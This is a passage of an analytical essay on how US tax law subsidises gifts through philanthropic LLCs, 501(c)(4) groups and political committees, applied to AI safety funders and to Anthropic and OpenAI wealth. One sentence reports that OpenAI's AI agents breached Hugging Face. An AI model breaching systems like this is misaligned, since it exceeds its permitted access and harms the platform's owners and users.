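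Some critics suspected a tax dodge. Zuckerberg answered that "we receive no tax benefit from transferring our shares" to the LLC, and that the couple would pay capital gains tax when the LLC sold them. Both statements are correct, but they cover only part of what an LLC can do with shares. The law professor Dana Brakman Reiser analyzed the other options in *Disruptive Philanthropy* (2019).

Moving shares into an LLC has almost no tax effect. The donor gets no deduction. The donor also owes no capital gains tax, because exchanging shares for ownership of the company doesn't count as a sale. Brakman Reiser argues that gift tax shouldn't apply, since the donor still controls the shares and can take them back.

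An LLC's owners pay tax on its income much as if they held its assets themselves. Suppose an LLC holds $100 million of shares that pay a 2 percent dividend. The owner owes up to $476,000 a year on the $2 million of dividends, while a private foundation with the same shares would owe $27,800. This extra tax is small for a founder whose shares pay little or no dividend, and Brakman Reiser points out that an LLC making risky investments may have little net income to tax.

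When the LLC gives something to a charity, its owners claim the deduction on their own tax returns, subject to the usual income limits. If the LLC gives shares without selling them first, nobody pays tax on the gain. So Zuckerberg would owe capital gains tax whenever CZI sold shares at a profit, but CZI could often avoid selling by giving the shares themselves to charities.

CZI's early projects show that an LLC's spending can be subsidized in some cases and not in others. CZI committed $3 billion over ten years to medical research, and a fifth of that went to Biohub, a nonprofit research institute. Zuckerberg and Chan can deduct grants like this. CZI also led a $24 million investment round in Andela, a company that trains software engineers in Africa. The couple couldn't deduct that investment, and they would owe tax on any profit. CZI also hired David Plouffe, a former adviser to President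 Obama, to run its policy work, and spending on lobbying isn't deductible either.

For a donor whose wealth far exceeds their income, an LLC can even produce larger deductions than a foundation. The donor in Example B, with an income of $50 million a year, could deduct only $60 million of a $1 billion gift to a foundation. If the same donor instead puts the shares in an LLC that gives $50 million of them to public charities each year for 20 years, the donor can deduct 30 percent of income, or $15 million, every year. These deductions total at least $300 million and save $105 million in tax at the 35 percent rate, compared with $21 million in Example B. The later savings are worth less because the donor has to wait for them. The donor could get the same result without an LLC by keeping the shares in a personal account and giving some away each year.

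If the owners die with money still in the LLC, their interest in the company is part of their taxable estate. They can avoid the tax by leaving that interest to a surviving spouse and then to charity, but Brakman Reiser notes that an LLC, unlike a foundation, can't pass a family's philanthropic assets from one generation to the next free of estate tax.

### What the owner of an LLC escapes

The owner of an LLC waits longer for a deduction and doesn't have to follow the rules for private foundations.

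- The LLC has no minimum payout, so it can hold its assets for decades without giving anything away.
- The LLC can do business with its owner. Google once planned to use its own technology and staff for philanthropic projects, such as tracking a fleet of rechargeable cars. If it had leased these to a private foundation it controlled, even for one dollar, the deal would have broken the ban on self-dealing.
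- The LLC can lobby and spend money on elections, under the same disclosure and campaign finance laws as other companies.
- The LLC files no public return. Its grants, investments and salaries can all stay private.

The owner can also change their mind. Money in a foundation must stay in charity, but nothing stops the owners of an LLC from taking its assets back. Marcus Owens, who used to run the IRS division for exempt organizations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that an LLC would give Zuckerberg and Chan "absolute control and complete privacy." (The Chronicle adds that many state attorneys general can still treat a company as a charity if its purpose is charitable.)

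*The Rise of Philanthropy LLCs and the Erosion of the Bargain* (Brakman Reiser and Dean, 2023) describes the use of LLCs for philanthropy as a retreat from the settlement of 1969, when Congress attached stricter rules to the tax benefits of foundations. The worry is reasonable, since an LLC's owners can get most of the income tax relief without accepting the rules. But the payout rule was aimed at donors who had already taken a deduction, and an LLC's owner gets no deduction while the money stays in the LLC. The owner gets one only after a charity has received the shares, and can't take them back.

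That defense is much weaker if the LLC gives to a donor-advised fund, because the owner then gets the deduction even if the money stays in the fund for years. Before CZI existed, Zuckerberg gave nearly $1.5 billion of stock to such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A critic who cares about delay should therefore worry more about these funds than about LLCs.

### Gifts of shares to 501(c)(4) organizations

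A 501(c)(4) organization appeals to donors who want to influence policy. It can spend without limit on lobbying and ballot measures, can put almost half its spending into political campaigns, and doesn't have to name its donors, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Congress Could End Tax Breaks for Gifts to Non-Profits with Political Agendas*. However, donors can't deduct their gifts to it as charitable contributions.

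But the donor keeps the relief from capital gains tax, which Philanthropy Daily puts at up to 23.8 percent of the gain, the same as for a gift of shares to a charity. The law firm Adler & Colvin (2017) explains that a 501(c)(4) organization takes over the donor's cost basis when it receives shares. If the donor paid nothing for shares now worth $100 million, the organization has an untaxed gain of $100 million. Because it is exempt, it normally owes no tax when it sells the shares.

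The other obstacle was the gift tax, which has a top rate of 40 percent. Nobody was sure whether it applied to gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, and the IRS caused alarm in 2011 by examining five donors. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and the Gift Tax* set out several arguments against applying the tax to money meant for advocacy. One was that donors haven't made a gift, because they get advocacy on their behalf in return. The research service found only a little case law to support such arguments, and thought the IRS wouldn't enforce the tax for the time being. According to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *The Gift Tax and Contributions to Section 501(c)(4) Organizations*, Congress settled the question on December 18, 2015, by exempting lifetime gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, unions and business leagues.

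The exemption doesn't apply to gifts made by will. If a very rich person leaves $100 million in shares to a 501(c)(4) organization, the estate gets no estate tax deduction and would owe $40 million on them. The same person could have given the shares away while alive and owed nothing, which is a strong incentive to give early.

At least two owners have given whole companies to 501(c)(4) organizations. Axios' *The ultimate billionaire tax dodge* (2022) reported that the owners of Tripp Lite, an electronics manufacturer, and Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, both did so within about a year. Barre Seid gave Tripp Lite, worth $1.6 billion, to the Marble Freedom Trust, a group run by the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo.

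Mill Law Center's *A Bleak Glimpse at Dark Money and Alternatives to Philanthropy* estimated that Seid avoided more than $1 billion in tax. It added $400 million of income tax on the gain, a figure from press reports, to $640 million of gift or estate tax, which is 40 percent of $1.6 billion. This counts some of the money twice. If Seid had sold the company and paid the $400 million, only $1.2 billion would have been left for his heirs, and 40 percent of that is $480 million. The total would then be $880 million, or 55 percent of the gift, and less if Seid would otherwise have spent the money or left it to a charity. Even so, a gift that earned no deduction may have cost the treasury more than half its value.

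A 501(c)(4) organization can lose part of its own tax exemption if it spends money on elections. It owes tax on the lesser of its investment income for the year and its spending to influence who wins public office. Suppose it receives the $100 million of shares, sells them, and spends $30 million supporting candidates that year. The gain counts as investment income, so it owes the 21 percent corporate rate on $30 million, or $6.3 million. If it spends the $30 million on lobbying or a ballot measure instead, it owes nothing.

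### Gifts of shares to political committees

Political parties, candidates' committees and super PACs fall under a different section of the tax code, 527. Donors can't deduct gifts to them. Section 84, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 84 Transfer of appreciated property to political organizations*, also treats a donor who gives appreciated shares as having sold them to the recipient at market value, so the gain is taxable.

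Terzo (2026), in *He Gave $100,000 of Stock to Fight a Wealth Tax*, gives the example of a retiree who bought stock decades ago for $5,000. It is now worth $100,000, and he gives it to a political organization that opposes a state wealth tax. He receives no cash, but he has to report a $95,000 gain and has no deduction to offset it.

The committee doesn't pay tax on the same gain again. Its basis in the shares is the donor's basis plus the gain on which the donor was taxable (FindLaw, *26 U.S.C. § 84*), so the retiree's committee starts with a basis of $100,000. If the shares rise further before the committee sells them, it owes tax on the increase, because political organizations pay tax on investment income, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). Gift tax doesn't apply to the donation.

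Federal tax law defines a political organization as one that aims to influence who holds public office, whatever it calls itself. So a committee that campaigns only on a ballot measure may register as a political committee under state law and still be a 501(c)(4) organization for federal tax. The retiree's tax bill depends on the group's federal status, so he should have asked about it before transferring the stock.

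### One gift by five routes

Suppose a founder paid nothing for listed shares now worth $100 million, and would otherwise sell them this year and spend the proceeds. The sale would bring the treasury $23.8 million in tax. For each route, the table shows how much of that tax the treasury loses, plus the value of any deduction. It counts only the donor's federal income tax.

| Route | Saved by the deduction | Gains tax avoided | Income tax forgone |
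|---|---|---|---|
| The LLC keeps the shares | $0 | $0, but $23.8m postponed | $0 |
| The LLC gives the shares to a public charity | Up to $35m | $23.8m | Up to $58.8m |
| The LLC gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) organization | $0 | $23.8m | $23.8m |
| The LLC sells the shares and spends the money on advocacy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The donor gives the shares to a political committee | $0 | $0 | $0 |

**The LLC keeps the shares.** The founder has postponed the tax, which is still due if the LLC sells. If it sells in ten years, paying the $23.8 million tax on today's gain then is like paying about $14.6 million now, at an interest rate of 5 percent, so the founder is $9.2 million better off than if they had sold immediately. But any shareholder who doesn't sell gets the same benefit, including one who never gives to charity. The tax disappears only if the founder dies still owning the shares or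 the LLC gives them to an exempt organization. Until then, a critic can object to how the country taxes wealth, but can't say that the founder has received a subsidy for giving.

**The LLC gives the shares to a public charity.** The founder saves the same $58.8 million as in the first row of Example A, so a gift made through the LLC still gets the full subsidy. Because of the income limits, a founder with an income of $50 million would save only $55.3 million, and one who had already used up those limits on other gifts only the $23.8 million.

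**The LLC gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) organization.** The founder gets no deduction but still gets relief from capital gains tax. This subsidy is fairly reliable because it doesn't depend on the founder's income.

If the LLC sells $100 million of shares to fund advocacy, the founder pays $23.8 million in tax and has $76.2 million left. To spend $100 million on advocacy, the LLC would have to sell about $131 million of shares. Giving $100 million of shares to a 501(c)(4) organization would provide the full $100 million, so the tax code makes it cheaper to pay for advocacy through an exempt group than directly.

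If the founder gives the shares to a political committee, the committee gets the full $100 million, but the founder owes $23.8 million in tax and has to pay it from other money. Premise 4 is false for this gift and for advocacy that the LLC funds directly.

As in Examples A and B, these figures change if the founder would not have sold the shares. For the 501(c)(4) gift, the subsidy is $54.3 million if the founder would have sold the shares and left the proceeds to heirs, and $40 million if the founder would have left the shares to heirs. It is zero if the founder would have left the shares to a charity at death. According to an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the tax benefits of giving appreciated property can be up to 60 percent of the gift even without the income tax deduction. That is slightly above the maximum here, though state taxes could account for the difference.

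### The donor's relief and the recipient's exemption

The $23.8 million in the 501(c)(4) row depends partly on the recipient's tax exemption. If the founder gave the shares to a friend, the founder would also owe no capital gains tax on the gift, but the friend would take over the founder's basis and owe the tax on selling. The 501(c)(4) organization takes over the basis too, but owes no tax when it sells because it is exempt.

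It still makes sense to count the avoided tax as relief for the gift, because the founder would have owed it on a sale. The organization's tax exemption on its later earnings is a separate benefit. If it keeps the $100 million and earns 5 percent, it normally owes nothing on the $5 million, while an individual could owe $1.19 million if the income was dividends or long-term gains. This benefit continues for as long as the organization holds the money, whoever gave it and whether they gave cash or shares.

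A donor who gives $100 million in cash to a 501(c)(4) organization gets no income tax relief, though the organization is itself tax-exempt. A critic could use that exemption to argue that the organization should disclose more, but not to show that the donor's contribution was partly public money. The case is different if the cash would otherwise have gone to heirs, because the gift then avoids gift or estate tax.

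### The California wealth tax campaign

This part of the tax code became an issue in California in November 2026 over Proposition 40, a ballot measure for a one-time 5 percent tax on people with at least $1 billion in assets. In *California Billionaires Got a Tax Break for Fighting the Wealth Tax*, Garden-Monheit and Linden (2026) argued that the measure's rich opponents had used a federal loophole for gifts of stock to pay for their campaign.

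Mission Local (2026) reported in August that the largest donor, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, had given $102 million to Building a Better California, a 501(c)(4) organization. The cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen had given $10 million and the venture capitalist John Doerr $7.5 million. The group spent more than $50 million on each of two competing measures. It also gave $5 million to the official committee against Proposition 40 and $5 million to each of the committees for the competing measures.

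Brin avoided about $24.3 million in federal capital gains tax if he gave shares that cost him almost nothing and that he would otherwise have sold, but he avoided none if he gave cash. Mission Local lists the donations in dollars and doesn't say whether he gave shares or cash, so readers can't work out the size of the tax break from its totals alone.

The assumption that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares is more plausible when a gift funds an election campaign than for most gifts to a foundation, which can hold shares for decades. A campaign has to buy advertising before election day, and a billionaire paying for it directly would probably have had to raise the cash by selling shares or borrowing against them.

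A donor who gives shares to a super PAC owes the gains tax. If the donor instead gives them to a 501(c)(4) organization, which sells them and passes on the cash, the donor can fund a ballot campaign without anyone paying that tax. *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure that will last* (Hong, 2026) reported that Brin's group was also spending on things other than the wealth tax. If the group began supporting candidates, it could owe some tax on its investment income.

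Defenders of these gifts can cite Andrews's baseline, on which people should pay tax only on what they consume or keep. A donor who gives away shares keeps none of the gain and claims no deduction against other income, so on this view the treasury has lost nothing it was owed. The defense is stronger here than for a gift of shares to charity, which also earns a deduction. But it fits this campaign badly, because someone with $10 billion would owe $500 million under Proposition 40, so paying to defeat it looks a lot like spending on oneself. Donors to AI safety advocacy usually have less to gain personally, though some own shares in companies that new rules would affect.

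The campaign also complicates the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on lobbying. The Court relied partly on charities' ability to lobby through a separate 501(c)(4) organization, whose donors can't deduct their gifts. But donors can now give appreciated stock to such an organization and receive a subsidy of up to 23.8 percent from capital gains relief alone.

Congress could remove the capital gains exemption for gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations without changing the rules for charities. Common Dreams describes a bill that would do this, the End Tax Breaks for Dark Money Act, from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Judy Chu. Whitehouse said that billionaires who try to influence politics in secret "should not be rewarded with taxpayer subsidies." This version of the tax-subsidy argument fits the evidence because it is about a particular tax break. Accepting it doesn't require the further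 claim that voters should choose how the money is spent.

### Tracing a particular grant

To test premise 4 for one grant, an outsider needs to know who made it, whether they gave cash or shares, what kind of organization received it, and whether the donor could use a deduction. The type of recipient is usually easy to find, but the donor's tax position is almost always private.

Many donors use several vehicles under one brand, so the name on a grant may not help much to identify which one made it. Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC* notes that CZI, the Omidyar Network and Arnold Ventures all include foundations alongside their LLCs. A grant from the foundation appears on its public tax return, but the donor received the tax relief earlier, when funding the foundation. A grant in 2026 could come from shares the donor gave and deducted in 2016, under that year's rates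 and limits.

If the LLC made the grant, there may be no official record of it. Some LLCs publish their grants voluntarily. MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving and the Ballmer Group both have searchable databases, but no public filing shows whether either list is complete. Others, such as Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, publish much less. In such cases an outsider can at best give a range. For a $100 million grant from an LLC to a public charity, the income tax forgone could range from zero (if the LLC gave cash and the owner couldn't use another deduction) to $58.8 million.

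## Applying the test to Coefficient Giving and other private donors

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, includes an LLC that earns no tax deduction and files no public return. The LLC employs people who recommend grants but makes none itself. A private foundation and several other organizations provide the money.

### Who pays for the grants

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of its staff work for one of two organizations that don't make grants. Coefficient Giving LLC employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants, and a nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Research, employs most of the researchers. The table also lists the four kinds of organization that award the money.

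| Organization | Role | Donor's tax relief | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation (private foundation) | Pays grants | Deduction, plus relief from capital gains tax | Grants, investments and main donors |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors (public charity) | Pays grants | The same, with higher limits on the deduction | Grants, but usually not donors |
| Donor-advised funds | Pay grants | The same as for a public charity | The sponsoring charity's grants, but not who recommended them |
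| Coefficient Giving Action Fund (501(c)(4)) | Pays grants | Relief from capital gains tax only | Grants, but not donors |
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Employs grant staff | None for its running costs | No public return |

The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page named the foundation as the most common payer and said that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of the grant money and covered the operating costs. Tuna chairs the LLC's board and is president of the foundation, and Moskovitz sits on both boards, so the couple help oversee both the advice and the money.

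Siviq, a website that compiles nonprofit tax returns, lists returns naming Tuna as an officer of the foundation, the research nonprofit, the public charity and the Action Fund. It also lists an older Good Ventures entity, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, that filed returns until 2018. That entity used the form for public charities, so the couple could probably deduct more of their gifts to it than of those to the foundation.

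Coefficient Giving also plans to work with more funders outside Good Ventures, according to its November 2025 announcement, *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*. Each of these funders will have a different tax position, so a subsidy rate calculated for Moskovitz and Tuna won't apply to every grant that Coefficient Giving recommends.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose an LLC

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained why it became an LLC. If it had been a private foundation, its donors could have deducted what they gave for its running costs, but its staff would have been less free to spend time on opportunities outside 501(c)(3) charities.

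As examples of such opportunities, Karnofsky cited two of Open Philanthropy's earlier recommendations: an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and a gift to a 501(c)(4) group for housing advocacy. He said it could also imagine supporting candidates for district attorney who favored criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy decided this flexibility was worth more than the lost tax benefit.

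The LLC therefore reduced the couple's tax relief. If, hypothetically, it costs $50 million a year to run and the couple could have deducted all of that at 37 percent, they gave up $18.5 million a year in tax relief. But the public lost some information, because the LLC doesn't file the returns that would show its salaries and other expenses.

Karnofsky expected the vast majority of recommended grants to go through 501(c)(3) vehicles, which would still file returns. He also promised that Open Philanthropy would keep publishing its reasons for many grants. Publishing them goes further than the law requires of a foundation, but it is voluntary.

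### What the foundation's returns show

The Good Ventures Foundation has received far more than it has paid out. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page gives these figures from its returns.

| Year to June | Contributions received | Paid out for charitable purposes | Assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $170 million | $344 million | $4.0 billion |
| 2023 | $1,911 million | $338 million | $5.9 billion |
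| 2024 | $801 million | $377 million | $7.9 billion |

The *Good Ventures Foundation* page on Kindora, a commercial database, summarizes a newer return, with $10.1 billion in assets, $2.6 billion in revenue and $293.5 million in giving. Kindora dates the return 2026, but the return includes grants for a training program held in the winter of 2024–25, so it probably covers the year to June 2025.

From 2013 to June 2024, the foundation received about $6.1 billion in contributions and paid out about $1.6 billion. Critics have a better argument in this gap than in the choice to fund AI safety. Donors have already received tax relief on money that charities may wait years to get, a delay the payout rule was meant to limit.

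Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 shows that it distributed $337.7 million, or 7.7 percent of its investment assets, when that rule required $196.8 million. The foundation could count the excess toward later years' minimums. So a critic who wants faster spending has to argue for a stricter rule. That argument would be weaker if the foundation is paying for most of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to give in 2026.

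Much of the money goes to causes other than AI. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* lists $203.4 million from Good Ventures for international development in 2024, much of it for malaria and other health programs. If a critic objects to the subsidy because voters give AI a low priority, that objection applies to only part of what the foundation does.

### The subsidy in one year's contributions

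The 2023 return also contains evidence about the tax relief for that year's $1.911 billion in contributions. The foundation received $2.01 billion for listed securities that had cost $235 million, a gain of $1.78 billion. It had started the year with only $881 million of stock, so much of the gain must have come from newly donated shares.

An individual with that gain would have owed up to 23.8 percent, or $423 million. The foundation owed 1.39 percent, or about $25 million. The difference of roughly $398 million is a subsidy if the couple would otherwise have sold the shares themselves.

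Moskovitz and Tuna might well have sold the shares. The foundation used its money to buy shares in hundreds of companies, and investors often sell stock to diversify like this. To diversify without giving the shares away, they would have had to pay the tax. But they signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, so they might have kept the shares and given them to charity later.

Their deduction is harder to estimate, because it depends on their income, which is private. To deduct all $1.911 billion of listed shares given to a foundation, they would have needed an income of about $1.6 billion a year for six years, and no other gifts counting toward the 20 percent limit. If their income was $200 million a year, they could have deducted at most $240 million. At the 37 percent rate then in force, that would have saved them $89 million, less than 5 percent of the gift.

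The next table gives the subsidy rate with no deduction and with a full deduction. It assumes that all the contributions were shares and that 88 percent of their value was untaxed gain, the same proportion as in the securities the foundation sold. It leaves out the foundation's own tax, which would lower most of the rates by about one percentage point.

| What the couple would otherwise have done | No deduction | Full deduction |
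|---|---|---|
| Sold the shares and spent the money | 21% | 58% |
| Sold the shares and left the money to heirs | 53% | 75% |
| Held the shares until death and left them to heirs | 40% | 62% |
| Held the shares until death and left them to charity | 0% | 37% |

The left-hand column is probably much closer to the truth, because few people have an income of $1.6 billion a year. The rows about heirs fit badly with the couple's pledge. A reasonable estimate is therefore between zero and about 25 percent, depending mainly on whether they would have sold the shares. The estimate would be much higher for someone who doubts the pledge.

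### Three AI safety grants

**Center for AI Safety.** This San Francisco nonprofit organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In the year to June 2023, the Good Ventures Foundation paid it about $9.2 million for general support, in amounts of $5.16 million and $4.03 million. At a subsidy rate between zero and 25 percent, the public's share was at most $2.3 million. This estimate is rough because some of the money may have come from contributions in earlier years, when the couple's tax position was different.

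The couple would have received any tax relief when they funded the foundation, not when it paid this grant. The return includes the grant's stated purpose but not the foundation's reasons for choosing the center.

**Center for Human-Compatible AI.** Open Philanthropy's name is on the 2016 grant that helped start this center at the University of California, Berkeley. In the year to June 2023, the foundation paid the university $2.12 million for it, and Kindora lists another $2.47 million in the newer return. Because a private foundation made these payments, the payout, self-dealing and disclosure rules applied to the money, even though an LLC's staff may have recommended the grants.

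The foundation paid Redwood Research $3 million in the year to June 2023 to run a shared office for people working on humanity's long-run future. Coefficient Giving has since given Redwood a grant of about $36.6 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI then brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups.

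The name Coefficient Giving doesn't identify who paid for the larger grant. If the foundation paid, the grant will appear in its return. If a donor-advised fund paid, the donor's deduction could be larger, and only Coefficient Giving's voluntary disclosure would connect the grant to a particular donor.

### Anthropic shares and untaxed growth

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the foundation could own some of its shares. The foundation's 2023 return lists stock in private companies such as Impossible Foods ($88.9 million) and Helion Energy ($27 million), but not Anthropic. However, it also reports $847 million of private equity and $173 million of venture capital without naming the companies, and Anthropic shares could be in either. The couple could also have donated shares after June 2023. Anyone assessing a 2026 grant would need to check the investment lists in later returns,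 and if Anthropic isn't there, the question would still be open.

Suppose the couple gave the foundation $10 million of Anthropic shares before the company went public, and the foundation later sold them for $1 billion. The couple's deduction would normally be limited to what they paid for the shares, so it would be at most about $10 million. The foundation would owe about $13.8 million in tax on the $990 million gain, while an individual who sold the shares would owe about $236 million. Nearly all the subsidy would therefore come from the lower tax on the gain.

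The same calculation applies to the rest of the portfolio. In June 2023 the foundation held $281 million of Microsoft, $278 million of Nvidia and $226 million of the chipmaker TSMC. If its Nvidia shares doubled and it sold them, it would owe $3.9 million on the increase, while an individual would owe about $66 million.

ProPublica's figures allow a rough estimate of the total. By June 2024 the foundation had $7.76 billion in net assets. Adding the $1.63 billion it had paid out and subtracting the $6.14 billion it had received leaves about $3.25 billion of growth, after taxes and investment costs. If private investors had paid 23.8 percent on all of that growth instead of the foundation's 1.39 percent, the treasury would have collected about $730 million more. That is close to the maximum, since much of the growth may be in shares the foundation hasn't sold. Most of the extra cost disappears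 if the couple would have held the same investments until death.

Coefficient Giving has tried to separate its AI work from financial gain. It will give the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity, any shares it receives from future investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the companies it funds. The commitment covers only future investments, so it doesn't show whether either organization already owns Anthropic shares.

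The commitment also doesn't reduce the subsidy much, if at all, because a US foundation can give shares to a foreign charity without paying tax on the full gain. The commitment does address a different concern, that a funder might recommend AI policies that raise the value of its own investments.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is an Estonian citizen who lives in Estonia. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which invites applications and has a group of recommenders assess them. The fund is mostly a way of choosing grants. Tallinn and a few other donors provide the money, so the tax relief depends on each donor and on the account that pays.

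If Tallinn isn't a US resident for tax purposes, he probably receives little or no US subsidy. The US generally doesn't tax foreigners who live abroad on their gains from selling shares, so giving the shares away avoids no US gains tax. A deduction would help him only if he had income that the US taxes, such as profits from a business there. Giving through an American donor-advised fund wouldn't change this, even though a US donor would get a large deduction for the same gift.

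Tallinn's home country doesn't completely settle his tax status. A foreigner can become a US tax resident by spending enough days in the country, even without moving there permanently, and nobody outside the tax authorities can check Tallinn's tax returns or how many days he spends in the US. The conclusion that his subsidy is small therefore rests on the public facts about where he lives.

The estate tax is a possible exception. When a nonresident foreigner dies, the US taxes their shares in American companies, with an exemption of only $60,000. If Tallinn would otherwise have left $100 million of such shares to his heirs, giving them to an American charity would avoid about $40 million in tax. But a nonresident can usually give US shares to heirs during their lifetime without owing US gift tax, so he could have avoided the estate tax without giving to charity. The subsidy would also be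 zero if he would otherwise have left the shares to an American charity.

Estonia might also give him some tax relief, but it caps an individual's deduction for gifts at €1,200 a year, which saves less than €300. If he avoided Estonian tax on a gain, Estonian taxpayers would bear that cost, so the tax-subsidy argument would support a claim by the Estonian public but not by American voters.

American charities that receive Tallinn's money have their own tax exemptions, which can justify disclosure rules whether or not he received a tax break.

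### Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. The institute, an American charity, valued the gift at about $665 million. The public contribution was probably far less than 40 percent of that value, or $266 million.

Buterin was born in Russia and grew up in Canada, but he could still have owed US tax in 2021, because the US taxes foreigners who live there. His tax residence that year isn't on public record. If he wasn't a US taxpayer, he received no US income tax relief.

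Even if he was one, his deduction was probably small. Shiba Inu's creators launched it in August 2020 and sent Buterin about half the supply without being asked. US law usually limits the deduction for property held for a year or less to what the donor paid for it. If Buterin gave the tokens within a year of receiving them and they were worth little when they arrived, he could have deducted very little.

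He would still have avoided tax on the gain if he would otherwise have sold the tokens. But in May 2021 he destroyed about 90 percent of the Shiba Inu he still held, worth billions of dollars on paper, saying he didn't want that kind of power. So he probably wasn't planning to sell the rest and keep the money. Selling them all would also have pushed the price down, so $665 million overstates what he could have earned.

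The best estimate of the US subsidy to Buterin is therefore close to zero, whichever country he lived in. The institute's tax exemption is probably worth more. If it invested $500 million of the proceeds at 5 percent, it would earn $25 million a year and, as a charity, owe little or no tax on that income.

### What Sacks and Weiss-Blatt object to

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology. She had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

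Weiss-Blatt put these donors' total giving at more than $1 billion and named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy objected to her account.

This is a complaint about influence, and it would be just as strong if none of the donors had received a tax break. Tallinn's and Buterin's money probably carried little or no US subsidy, yet it counts toward the total just as Moskovitz's does. The objection to Bankman-Fried's gifts is more serious than either complaint, because he had stolen money from FTX's customers. They had a direct claim to that money, while taxpayers have no such claim to a deductible gift.

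The spending totals are also weak evidence that donors manufactured public opinion. They show that a small group paid for many organizations, which is a fair reason to ask how independent those organizations are. To show that the organizations caused public distrust of AI, Sacks would need evidence that people would otherwise have trusted it. Many Americans oppose data centers in their communities, for example, and they can do so without having heard of any group Open Philanthropy funds.

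In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of about $2.9 billion in funding, which combined past grants with projections. Any estimate of the subsidy has to separate the two. A projected grant may come from money already in a foundation, for which the donor has already received tax relief, or from shares the donor still owns, for which there has been no relief yet. A grant from a donor who owes no US tax may never involve any relief. Multiplying the whole $2.9 billion by 40 percent, which gives $1.16 billion, would ignore these differences.

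The Bull Moose Project, another critic, has published much larger figures. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about the group's report, which claims that a network centered on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion is unlikely to be for AI safety alone, since Coefficient Giving has given about $7 billion to all causes since 2011. The $37.8 billion in pledges has the same problem as Weiss-Blatt's projections.

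The report also counts more than $611 million in political spending, including donations to candidates, almost all of them Democrats. These donations are the least subsidized, though opponents of AI regulation may find them the most objectionable. Gifts to candidates and political committees get neither a deduction nor relief from capital gains tax. A critic who wants to restrict this spending needs an argument about money in politics, because the tax-subsidy argument doesn't apply to it.

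Coefficient Giving's decision to give away its future AI shares is a better reply to these critics than any calculation of its tax relief. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that the decision is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. This addresses the suspicion that its donors could profit from the rules they support, but they still have just as much influence over which AI safety groups get money.

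## Applying the test to wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have produced charitable pledges and holdings many times larger than the Good Ventures Foundation's assets. Three of these pools of wealth come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Another is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

| Pool | Approximate value | Who could claim a deduction |
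|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder, after transferring shares |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company match | $66 billion | Employees for their own shares, the company for the match |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company, when the fund gives to a charity |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | Nobody today, though early donors could deduct their gifts |

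The Anthropic values are based on the offering price of $83 a share and change with the market. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund, the employees' shares and the match were together worth about $136 billion at that price and $144 billion three trading days later. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic says its three pools add up to roughly a fifth of its shares. The OpenAI figure dates from the company's restructuring in October 2025.

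### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 a share, the average founder has $20 billion and has pledged $16 billion of it.

Anthropic's stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give, and they could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. Any cost to the treasury may not come for some time, because the founders agreed to hold most of their shares for up to 365 days after November 18, 2026, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

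Before the listing, a founder who gave shares to a private foundation could probably have deducted almost nothing. Now that the shares have a market price, founders can generally deduct that price whether they give to a foundation or a donor-advised fund. The exception for families that give a foundation more than 10 percent of a company shouldn't matter here, since the average founder owns about 1.4 percent of Anthropic.

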